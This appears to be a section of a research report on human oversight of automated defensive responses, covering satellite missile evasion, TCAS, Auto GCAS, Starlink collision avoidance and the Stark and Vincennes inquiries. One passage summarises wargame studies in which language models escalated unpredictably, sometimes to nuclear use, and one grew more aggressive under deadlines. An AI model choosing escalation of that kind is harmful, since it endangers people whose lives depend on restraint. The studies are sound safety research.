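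Blame may affect how operators use a veto. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) point out that someone who overrides an AI will be blamed personally if the decision turns out badly, while someone who accepts the AI's decision can blame the AI. An operator with this incentive will seldom stop an evasive burn. Letting the burn proceed is usually right if the rule is strict, but the same incentive is dangerous when the machine is about to fire a weapon.

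### A veto that comes too late

Sometimes the machine completes an action before the supervisor understands what it is doing. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that such an action is in practice taken without authority, even if a person was nominally supervising. The commander is responsible for the result but never made the decision, and an enemy can plan around supervision that is too slow to affect the outcome.

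Faster analysis by AI may not help, because people still have to check it. Amoroso and colleagues discuss nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. An AI that detects the launch sooner gives leaders more time to think, but because a single false alarm could be catastrophic, they would have to verify its output, which could use up all the time saved.

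They also discuss reports about Israel's use of AI to recommend bombing targets in Gaza. An anonymous source told journalists that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that the target was male. Kahn and colleagues cite later reporting and think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. Commanders could give officers more time to choose targets for a planned strike, but they can't extend the 19 seconds a ship's crew has when facing the faster sea-skimming missile.

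Oktenli's remedy is for the system to pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive in time. In missile defence, this may let the missile through, as may the Pentagon directive's duty to stop or ask. But he would vary the requirement for authorisation with the stakes, and gives repositioning as an example of an action a system might take by itself, so an evasive burn would probably qualify.

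The usual reply is that people exercise their judgement when they write the rule and switch it on. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes control by design from control as a "finger on the button". It finds that US policy requires both while a weapon operates, but that a weapon may have only control by design when the military need is urgent.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, takes this further with "advance control directives", modelled on the document in which a patient states what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Before authorising a fast system, commanders would work through its decisions in a slowed-down simulation, with advice from experts. For a satellite, a commander could watch a nine-minute missile flight over an hour and stop to ask why the rule had not yet triggered a manoeuvre.

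The medical comparison suits evasion better than shooting. Patients decide about their own bodies, and an owner decides about its own satellite, but a shot affects people who never agreed to the directive. Rehearsing the rule in simulation is also limited, because a commander sees only how it works in the cases someone thought to include.

Devitt proposes a method and leaves the specific limits to its users. An experiment could show whether the method works. Half of a group of officers would rehearse in slow motion before writing a rule, the other half would write theirs from a briefing, and researchers would run both sets of rules on the same unseen radar tracks. This would cost less than testing crews in real time, and it would measure the decision that matters for an advance permission, which is what officers choose to write in the rule.

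### People playing at war in space

War games let an opponent respond to a person's choice, whereas experiments with supervisors usually end once the choice is made. In *Escalation and Deterrence in the Second Space Age*, Harrison, Cooper and colleagues (2017) describe a war game that CSIS and the Secure World Foundation ran in November 2016. Eighteen people from government, industry, universities and policy organisations formed four teams, each representing a fictional country. They played three scenarios of three moves each, and a control group decided the results using preset probabilities of success.

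Each move in the tabletop exercise described in the Secure World Foundation's *Space Crisis Dynamics and Uncertainty TTX Summary Report* (2017) took about an hour. In the opening round, the agenda allowed 40 minutes of that hour for team discussion. A satellite in low orbit would have far less time to respond, and the published account describes no automatic responses.

The teams were generally reluctant to destroy satellites. The only physical attack in space came in the last scenario, when one team steered two of its own satellites, which an opponent had already blinded, into that opponent's working satellites. The attackers later admitted that they had not considered the debris, and the other teams thought the attack was disproportionate. The attack also shows why an unexpected burn can alarm people, since a satellite can use the thrusters it dodges with to ram another satellite.

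Other moves suggest how an automatic rule might have changed the game. In the second scenario, three objects that had looked like old debris began to drift along the geostationary belt, and one approached a missile-warning satellite. One of their owner's first moves was to pull them back to a safe distance. With a distance trigger, the warning satellite could have burned its fuel before that happened. In the third scenario, a solar storm disabled several satellites, and one team's attack passed for storm damage. A rule that treated a sudden loss of contact as evidence of an attack would have caused the opposite mistake, by classifying storm damage as an attack.

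When one team put its anti-satellite weapons on alert, the opposing alliance immediately sent special forces and cruise missiles against the launch sites. A government that openly activated an advance permission to fire might provoke a similar reaction. Activating a permission to dodge would give an opponent much less reason to strike first.

Harrison and colleagues warn against generalising from one exercise. Even if the three scenarios had been independent, one physical attack among them would be compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 91 per cent. The scenarios were not independent, because the same people stayed in the same teams and discussed the earlier rounds. Most of the players also knew a lot about space, which may explain why they were so cautious about debris.

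In a later game reported by SpaceNews, a Eutelsat OneWeb communications satellite tries to avoid a Chinese satellite during a crisis over Taiwan, but the manoeuvre fails and Beijing makes a formal legal complaint. The players representing the company looked for data to prove that it was not at fault. The game's designers wrote the complaint into the scenario, so it is not evidence that China would make one, but the game does give a practical reason for a satellite to record why it moved.

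### Autonomous systems and language models

A RAND team led by Yuna Huh Wong ran a war game with autonomous systems, set in a future confrontation in East Asia and described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and some used that choice to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This single game shows one way such escalation could happen, but not how likely it is.

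The danger depends heavily on how the automatic rules interact. If two satellites both have rules to move away when another spacecraft comes close, they will usually separate and stop. If an inspector has a rule to follow its target and the target has a rule to move away, the pair may keep moving until one runs low on fuel. If two armed satellites each have a rule to fire when attacked, one mistaken response can start an exchange of fire. A commander who checks only their own rule would miss the last two problems.

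Language models make it possible to run many more games. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each game, eight copies of the same model ran eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. Each model played each of three scenarios ten times. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The models are now several generations old.

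In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it knew there was a deadline. This is a reason to test any model under the time limits it would actually face, although a deadline measured in turns is different from having 35 seconds to save a satellite.

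A result that appears in nearly every run is good evidence about those models with those instructions, but much weaker evidence about governments. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people directly in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), using a game about a crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts. The models' choices broadly resembled those of the human teams but differed significantly in particular actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made surprisingly little difference, which suggests that it was not really simulating different people.

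None of these language-model games tested advance permission for a satellite to manoeuvre. In most of them the model chose each action, whereas such a permission fixes the response before the crisis starts. A more useful game would give both sides written rules, let software carry them out in seconds and leave people or models to deal with the consequences over the following hours. Running it thousands of times could identify pairs of rules that trigger each other, while there is still time to rewrite them, but it would not give the probability of a war.

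## Operating records of aircraft and satellites that avoid collisions automatically

Airliners, fighters and civil satellites already make evasive manoeuvres under rules that people approved beforehand. The largest satellite fleet makes more than a thousand a day. No government has published a record of its satellites dodging missiles, which is a harder task than avoiding debris and other spacecraft, as these satellites do, or avoiding the ground and other aircraft. Even so, these systems have failed in ways that are relevant to anyone writing rules for evading missiles.

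### How TCAS chooses a command

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on most airliners, sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft about once a second. A transponder on each aircraft replies with its altitude, and TCAS calculates the distance from the time the reply takes. It then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the two aircraft are closest. Two airliners flying head-on at 250 metres per second each are 17.5 kilometres apart when 35 seconds remain.

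At cruising height, TCAS issues a command when the estimated time to closest approach falls to 35 seconds, provided that the aircraft will also be at nearly the same altitude. The limit falls in steps to 15 seconds at lower heights, where aircraft fly closer together and a longer limit would set off constant alerts. TCAS also applies a minimum distance, because two aircraft converging slowly could be dangerously close while the estimated time was still above the limit. The crew usually hears "traffic, traffic" some seconds before a command. This alert tells them to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre.

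Commands apply only to climb and descent, because the antenna measures direction too crudely for TCAS to choose a turn. TCAS calculates the result of climbing and of descending, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to react. It generally picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance, but gives priority to one that keeps the two aircraft from crossing each other's altitude. It then picks the mildest command that leaves enough distance. The pilot may have to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, keep the present rate, level off, or avoid moving towards the other aircraft's altitude. If the vertical gap isn't opening fast enough, TCAS can raise the required rate to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the command.

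An airliner climbing at 1,500 feet per minute gains about 700 feet in 35 seconds, including the pilot's reaction time. If the other aircraft starts at the same altitude and descends at the same rate, they pass about 1,400 feet apart.

The two aircraft must not both climb, so the TCAS that selects a direction first sends the other a message ruling out that direction. If both select the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a permanent identifying number, changes its selection. Satellites from different countries have no such tie-break rule when they dodge the same missile.

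### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at right angles at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev carried 69 people, most of them children, and the freighter had a crew of two. Both aircraft had TCAS, and an air traffic control centre in Zurich was directing them.

One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the on-screen conflict warning and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment and repeatedly tried to phone Zurich but could not get through.

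| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not take it in |
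| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Tupolev had just begun to descend when TCAS issued a climb command. The copilot pointed out that this contradicted the controller's instruction, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller also told them the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. The crew may have thought there was a third aircraft that TCAS could not detect, which would have given them another reason to trust the controller, who had radar.

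The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet when the aircraft collided. If the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, it would have passed about that far above the Tupolev. If the Tupolev had climbed, as TCAS instructed, the two would also have stayed apart. Either instruction alone would probably have been enough. The collision happened because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS.

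The German investigators found that international procedures, national regulations and manufacturers' guides were incomplete and partly contradictory, and did not settle whether crews should follow the controller or TCAS when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's operating manual described controllers' instructions as a most important safeguard and TCAS as an additional aid, although another passage forbade manoeuvring against a TCAS command. The same conflict had arisen in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's order to descend while its TCAS was commanding a climb. About 100 people were injured.

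In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports a command, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

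Engineers also changed the software. TCAS could already reverse a command, but the version on these aircraft did not do so when both were descending within about 100 feet of each other. Version 7.1 checks whether an aircraft is following its command, and can reverse the commands if both aircraft are moving in the same vertical direction.

Letting an operator stop a satellite's burn partway is less attractive when several satellites are manoeuvring together. Stopping a lone satellite's burn mostly saves fuel. But if two neighbouring satellites are burning in directions chosen to keep them apart, cancelling one burn could put them back on conflicting paths. The permission has to specify whether the operator may cancel one burn or must cancel both.

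### Letting the autopilot follow the command

TCAS originally left all the flying to the pilot. Some crews reacted late, pulled too hard, or went the wrong way. One older command, "adjust vertical speed", required pilots to climb or descend more slowly, yet some did the opposite. Version 7.1 replaced it with "level off".

In 2009 Airbus introduced an autopilot function on the A380 that flies the collision-avoidance command itself, and it later offered the function on other models. The autopilot reacts sooner and more consistently than a pilot, and it avoids the violent manoeuvres that can injure passengers or bring an aircraft too close to a third one. The pilot can still disconnect it, so in the terms used for drone operators, management by consent becomes management by exception. A crew in the Tupolev's position would have had to disconnect the autopilot to obey the controller.

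Airbus also addressed a common false alert. An aircraft climbing quickly towards an assigned altitude 1,000 feet below another can trigger a TCAS command, because TCAS does not take into account that the autopilot is about to level off. A separate Airbus function reduces the climb rate earlier, so that TCAS no longer predicts a conflict. This prevents the alert without making TCAS less sensitive to real conflicts.

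TCAS's built-in limits have prevented it from responding fully to real threats. It gives no climb or descend commands below about 1,000 feet, where a descent could be fatal and traffic near runways would cause constant alerts. In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided at around 300 feet near Washington, killing 67 people. The jet's crew had heard a "traffic, traffic" alert about 20 seconds earlier, but the jet was too low for TCAS to command a manoeuvre.

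TCAS also needs a reply from the other aircraft. In 2006, a business jet whose transponder was not transmitting collided with a Boeing 737 over Brazil, and all 154 people on the 737 died. Both aircraft had TCAS, but neither system could detect the other aircraft, so neither crew received an instruction to avoid the collision.

### Auto GCAS and the last possible moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, because a warning is no help to a pilot who has lost consciousness. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The usual causes are distraction, disorientation and blackouts from hard turns.

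Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who passed out during a turn of more than 8 g. The F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet while the instructor radioed the student to recover. With less than four seconds left before impact, the jet automatically rolled upright, pulled into a 5-g climb and levelled off.

The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot, and if the pilot does nothing, it flies one pre-authorised manoeuvre and hands control back. This resembles run-time assurance, except that the system overrides a human controller.

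Auto GCAS has to meet three requirements in strict order:

1. **Do no harm.** It must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in a dangerous situation.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must leave the pilot free to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation, and act only when it has to.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must manoeuvre the aircraft away from the ground.

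Auto GCAS exists to keep aircraft from hitting the ground, but that goal ranks last in its order of priorities. If engineers had instead assigned a penalty to failing each goal, the large penalty for a crash could have justified many early interventions during ordinary low flying. The strict order prevents this, although it means that some threats will be missed. That is sensible because pilots will not fly with a system that keeps taking the controls, and may switch it off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues studied test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS and use the term "nuisance budget", which suggests that pilots will tolerate only a limited number of unwanted activations.

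The system meets the second requirement by waiting until the last moment. Suppose a fighter is diving at 250 metres per second, 60 degrees below the horizontal. In a steady 5-g pull, it would lose about 750 metres of height before levelling out. At that height, it would be three and a half seconds from hitting the ground if it did not pull up. The system has to act slightly earlier to allow for rolling upright and for errors in the map. A conscious pilot who meant to recover would normally have started by then, so an activation this late is strong evidence that something is wrong.

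The late start also leaves little margin for a human override. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, cites an early test team that let pilots override the system at any time because they insisted on final authority. A 0.3-second override in the wrong direction lost hundreds of feet of altitude. In the dive above, pausing the recovery for 0.3 seconds would lose over 200 feet, and pushing the nose down would lose more. The testers concluded that complete freedom to override reduced protection. Lockheed Martin still lists a pilot override among the system's features.

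### Counting the saves

In the latest count, reported on 2 December 2026 by NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm said Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Israel was about to install the system on its own F-16s. Lockheed Martin's undated web page gives the same numbers, so the count may not include recent cases. AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, listed 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved in 2021. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

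These are good results for a system with one permitted response. In 2016, the Air Force expected it to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life, and it has already saved more. The US Navy is also adopting it for Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week (2026).

A count of saves alone doesn't give a success rate. Shapiro recounts how the programme stalled in the 1990s because of accident data that a later reviewer, Colonel Pete Mapes, found unusable. The study he received counted crashes without the flying hours needed to calculate a rate. After adding the hours, Mapes found that most deaths in fighters and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

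The public record of Auto GCAS also seems to lack totals for needless activations and for equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes two F-16 pilots who died when their aircraft hit the ground in late 2014, but installation had begun only that September, so their deaths are little evidence of how well the system works. Older fighters without compatible digital computers could not use the original software.

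Tests give a better idea of reliability. By the autumn of 2010, engineers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, which is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 560 recoveries. The recoveries were also planned, whereas a real emergency may combine a bad map, an unusual attitude and a pilot pulling the wrong way. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes later changes to the path predictions, height margins and recoveries that widened the protection and reduced nuisance activations.

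Such improvements are possible because the terrain is mapped and does not move, so engineers can repeat a test flight towards the same hill with one margin changed and compare the results.

### Starlink's threshold

SpaceX moves a Starlink satellite when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, according to its July report to the US communications regulator (SpaceX, 2026). The company puts the industry standard at 1 in 10,000. Its own threshold used to be 1 in 100,000, about 33 times the current one. It also applies criteria based on how closely the objects will pass.

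Starlink satellites made 207,152 collision-avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or about 1,140 a day. First-generation satellites averaged 36 manoeuvres a year each, and second-generation satellites averaged 46. The earlier totals come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*.

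| Six months ending | Avoidance moves |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The jump in avoidance manoeuvres in early 2025 is hard to interpret because SpaceX also lowered its threshold for manoeuvring in that period, as de Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. The jump does not mean that orbit became three times as dangerous.

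Almost none of these moves prevented a collision. If every encounter had been exactly at the threshold, preventing one collision would have taken about 3.3 million moves, or eight years at the latest rate. Many encounters were riskier, so the moves prevented collisions more often than that, but still rarely.

That can be worthwhile because each move is tiny. By the displacement estimate used earlier, a forward burn of 1 centimetre per second shifts a satellite by about 1.3 kilometres over 12 hours, but by only about 6 metres if it is made ten minutes before impact. At that size, 46 moves a year would use less than half a metre per second of velocity change.

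### What went wrong in 22 cases

SpaceX also reports every event in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended. There were 22 in the latest six months, about one for every 9,400 moves. None of the causes it gives is a satellite choosing the wrong manoeuvre:

| Cause | Events |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites without adequate screening or predictions | 5 |
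| Temporary outage of the US tracking website | 3 |
| Poor or missing path data from a satellite that can manoeuvre | 2 |

A single badly tracked object with long booms accounted for five of the radar cases. The safety checks for the launch of the new satellites had ended, but the US military had not yet catalogued them, leaving a gap of between a day and several weeks. In all these cases the satellites needed better or earlier data, and a better manoeuvre planner would not have helped.

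SpaceX complains that some operators send predicted paths that are physically implausible, omit planned burns or understate their uncertainty. It adds that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither path data nor contact details. Understated uncertainty is particularly bad for an automatic rule because the calculated collision probability can fall below the threshold even when the real risk is high.

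### Who moves and who stays still

In 2019, SpaceX and the European Space Agency (ESA) were still using email to decide how to handle close approaches between their satellites. In late August, they learned that Aeolus, an ESA satellite that measured winds, would pass close to a Starlink satellite. SpaceX replied that it did not plan to move. The estimated probability of a collision was then about one in 50,000, well below the industry standard for manoeuvring.

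Later tracking raised the estimated probability of a collision to more than one in 1,000. SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept the person on duty from seeing the new messages. ESA stopped waiting and moved Aeolus on 2 September, half an orbit before the closest approach, raising its path by about 350 metres. It was the first time ESA had moved a satellite to avoid one from a large constellation.

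SpaceX's first decision was reasonable given the data it had. The two sides had no agreement that automatically reassigned responsibility when the probability of a collision rose or when one side stopped answering.

In spring 2021, the satellite company OneWeb planned to steer one of its satellites around a Starlink satellite. OneWeb said that SpaceX had switched off automatic avoidance on the Starlink satellite to allow the manoeuvre. SpaceX disputed OneWeb's account of how dangerous the encounter was. Switching the system off made sense either way, because an unexpected automatic burn could have undone OneWeb's manoeuvre.

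NASA had agreed on a simpler rule with SpaceX that March, under which Starlink satellites move out of the way and NASA's craft stay on their paths. This avoids interrupting NASA's science missions. Like the TCAS tie-break, it also prevents the two sides from dodging into each other, but it requires no message during the encounter. Its weakness is that NASA's craft may stay on course while a faulty Starlink satellite fails to move. In its latest report, SpaceX mentions regular meetings and exchanges of path data with NASA but does not repeat the rule about who moves.

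When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits on its way elsewhere, SpaceX usually divides responsibility for avoiding a collision by time. The other operator may move its satellite while the encounter is still far off, and SpaceX takes over closer to it. If the first attempt fails or only partly reduces the risk, a Starlink satellite can still move. This is safer than making one operator responsible for the whole period, as long as both know when SpaceX takes over.

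NASA is trying to automate more of the negotiation with Starling, a mission of four small satellites that it launched in July 2023 and later used for traffic-coordination tests with Starlink. Pavanello and colleagues describe the aim as continuous monitoring of debris, active satellites and the satellites' planned manoeuvres, with little need for operators to contact each other. That would address the missed messages in the Aeolus case. But both operators in the tests want to cooperate, so the tests cannot show what would happen if an operator withheld its plans.

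### Most decisions are still made on the ground

For most satellites, people on the ground still decide whether to manoeuvre. The US Space Force compares the paths of all catalogued objects every 24 hours and notifies operators of close approaches. The operators then analyse the warning, plan a manoeuvre and upload it, so specialists must be available around the clock. Pavanello and colleagues expect this to become unsustainable as the number of encounters grows.

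Some researchers consider only the design of the manoeuvre realistic for a satellite's own computer, with the decision to carry it out still made on the ground. Starlink goes further, since SpaceX describes its avoidance system as onboard, but the satellites still depend on warnings from the ground. In three of the 22 failures, the warning did not arrive in time.

A military satellite may have permission to dodge a missile when its link to the ground fails. It can act on that permission only if it can detect the missile with its own sensors or gets tracking data from other satellites.

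### When the other party is trying to hit you

Short lists of responses work for these systems because a few measurements are enough to identify the danger, and the same few manoeuvres nearly always avoid it. The rules don't need a condition about hostile intent, because mountains and falling rocket stages don't react, and the crew of another airliner will react but also wants to avoid the collision.

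An attacker can use the same cooperation against the defender. When TCAS announces that an aircraft will climb, the other aircraft descends, but a pursuer that received the message would climb too. SpaceX publishes its satellites' predicted paths so that others can avoid them. A military satellite that published its path before dodging a missile would reveal its new position to the attacker. If it kept the burn secret, neighbouring satellites could not plan around it, and the risk of an accidental collision would rise.

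Attackers can also exploit automatic avoidance systems by supplying false data. In 2024, researchers showed in a laboratory that an attacker with suitable radio equipment could make TCAS respond to aircraft that did not exist. Interference can cause false alerts even without an attacker. In March 2025, several airliners approaching Washington received TCAS alerts when no conflicting aircraft was nearby, and Senator Ted Cruz attributed the alerts to government tests of counter-drone equipment. A hostile satellite operator could upload a false path to provoke a burn, or an accurate-looking one to prevent it.

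Starlink's record also shows how little effort a provocation might take. One Chinese satellite, Tiantie, accounted for 1,809 Starlink manoeuvres in six months, about ten a day. Nothing suggests that its operator intended this. Tiantie shared the region with a very large fleet whose satellites manoeuvre even when the risk of collision is extremely small. Starlink can sustain these manoeuvres because they are spread over thousands of satellites with efficient thrusters. A single military satellite could not as easily sustain the much larger burns it would need to dodge missiles.

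The timing of Auto GCAS is also poorly suited to evading a missile. The system can safely wait as long as the aircraft has enough height to recover, because the ground does not move. If a satellite waits, a homing interceptor has less time to correct its course, but the satellite also has less time to get out of the way.

Engineers are beginning to test automatic evasion against a pursuer. In February, the American aerospace engineers' society relayed a report that artificial intelligence aboard an experimental fighter had evaded a simulated missile (AIAA, 2026). Flying the manoeuvre in a real aircraft is a more demanding test than a computer simulation alone. However, the missile could use only the tactics its programmers had given it, and an enemy would have good reason to choose others.

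## Investigations of defensive responses that failed

Ships and missile batteries have used automatic defences in combat for decades, and official inquiries have reconstructed several of their failures almost second by second. No government has published such an inquiry about a satellite. The ships and batteries fired at threats instead of dodging them, so a mistaken response could kill people.

During the Iran-Iraq War, two US warships made opposite mistakes in the Persian Gulf less than fourteen months apart. The Navy revised its rules of engagement between the two incidents.

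### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in international waters. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Iraq was then close to being an American ally, and the attack seems to have been a mistake. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the inquiry, and the U.S. Navy (2018) released his findings of fact with his opinions blacked out.

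The rules in force gave the captain the right and responsibility to defend the ship against an attack or the imminent threat of one. They included the statement "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack". The crew had to ask a potentially hostile aircraft for its identity and intentions, warn it if it kept approaching without a satisfactory answer, and then take further steps.

| Minutes before the first hit | What happened |
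|---|---|
| 11 | Stark's radar picks up the fighter |
| 6 | With the fighter 80 km away, an operator asks to send the standard warning, and the officer in charge answers, "No, wait" |
| 4 | The fighter turns towards Stark at 60 km, and nobody notices |
| 2 | The fighter fires its first missile, and the officer in charge notices the turn |
| 1 | Stark makes its first radio call, and the fighter fires again |
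| 0 | The first missile hits, followed by the second within 30 seconds |

The crew had about four minutes after the turn and two after the first launch, far more than the 19 seconds a ship has against the faster sea-skimming missile described earlier. But hardly anything was ready, and Stark fired nothing. Its Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that in automatic mode finds and shoots at incoming missiles by itself, stayed on standby throughout. The technician who operated it had gone to the toilet 19 minutes before the hit. The officer sent to the weapons console first had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get out of the chair. A lookout saw the missile coming and reported it, but the report never reached the officer in charge.

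The captain and the officer in charge also had different beliefs about the ship's state of readiness. The captain later said the gun had been in manual mode and there was no time to switch it to automatic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. Sharp's finding that the gun was on standby is better evidence, because his team examined the equipment and questioned the crew under formal procedures.

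According to an analysis from the U.S. Naval Institute, the crew was so relaxed because Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. If every mission had been an equal chance to attack an American warship, that record would be compatible with a true attack rate of up to about 0.9 per cent. A risk of that size would justify staffing the weapons console, though hardly shooting at a friendly country's aircraft. The operator of the radar-warning receiver had also switched off its audible missile alarm because it went off too easily.

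Sharp blamed the ship's command. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports his conclusion that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly. He also found the rules sufficient for Stark to defend itself without taking the first hit. An encounter involving the destroyer USS Coontz supports his finding on the rules. Three days before the attack on Stark, an Iraqi fighter approached Coontz, which was operating under the same rules. The destroyer's crew asked the fighter for identification, turned the ship so that its weapons could be aimed at the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys, without firing.

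The Phalanx gun might not have saved Stark even if it had been set to fire automatically. The missiles came from close to the edge of the gun's arc of fire, it had been intermittently failing one of its tests, and nobody had fired it since March.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

The Navy revised the rules after the attack. The public version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) omits almost all of the new text but includes a description by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He said the new rules clarified commanders' authority to act on hostile intent, stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at, and gave them an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their crews.

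A second change came in April 1988, when President Reagan let US ships engage Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchant ships. Until then, US ships could manoeuvre aggressively to deter attacks on neutral shipping but could fire only to defend themselves, according to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018). After the change, a US captain could answer a distress call from a nearby neutral tanker, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Authorizes Defense of Neutral Ships in Gulf*.

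On 3 July, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airport. The flight was 27 minutes late and heading almost straight for the ship. Just over seven minutes passed between detection and missile impact. The captain knew of the aircraft for less than four of those minutes, and for most of that time he was watching the gunboats. One of the ship's fore and aft guns had jammed, so the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turns threw books and equipment across the control room.

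The ship's computer recorded the airliner's flight correctly. The captain heard something else:

| | Recorded by the ship | Reported to the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet at impact | Descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots, nearly steady at the end | Increasing |
| Transponder | A civilian code only | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Course | Inside its airway, about 3.4 nautical miles from the centre | Leaving the route for an attack position |

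The transponder error fairly clearly arose from the setting on an operator's receiver. The receiver picked up replies from a fixed distance, which he had to change by hand as the aircraft approached. He left it set on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and unusual atmospheric conditions that day probably carried a signal from a military aircraft parked there.

Nobody has fully explained the reported descent. One sailor kept calling it out over the internal circuit, although his own screen should have shown a climb. Navy doctors suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress distorts new information to fit what they already believe. He may also have read the distance as the height. Three others supported him, but the inquiry could not establish that they had reached that conclusion independently. If each person misreads a height one time in ten, the chance that all four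 are wrong is one in 10,000 when they read it independently, but one in ten when three of them repeat what the first said.

The captain's air defence adviser could have checked the height on his console but trusted the report. The large shared displays could not show height. One officer jumped up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The crew also sent repeated radio warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies, but did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing. The inquiry thought the pilot was probably too busy to be monitoring the civilian frequency.

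People controlled this engagement throughout. An operator pressed the button authorising fire, and the captain turned a key. The missiles killed all 290 people on the airliner. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was broken, and the other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting that stopped it from shooting.

The inquiry found no negligence or culpable conduct by anyone in the US Navy. It put much of the blame on stress, lack of time and Iran's decision to let an airliner fly towards a battle. It recommended clearer warnings, altitude readings on the large displays, and a receiver that follows the selected aircraft automatically. It also recommended leaving the rules of engagement unchanged.

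### How much the new rules explain

Ships under the same rules behaved very differently, which is a reason to doubt that the Navy replaced a rule that was too strict with one that was too loose.

| Ship | Rules | Approaching aircraft | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coontz, May 1987 | Old | Iraqi fighter | Challenged it, prepared to fire, held fire |
| Stark, May 1987 | Old | Iraqi fighter | Prepared almost nothing |
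| Sides, July 1988 | Revised | Iran Air 655 | Challenged it and judged it no threat |
| Vincennes, July 1988 | Revised | Iran Air 655 | Shot it down |

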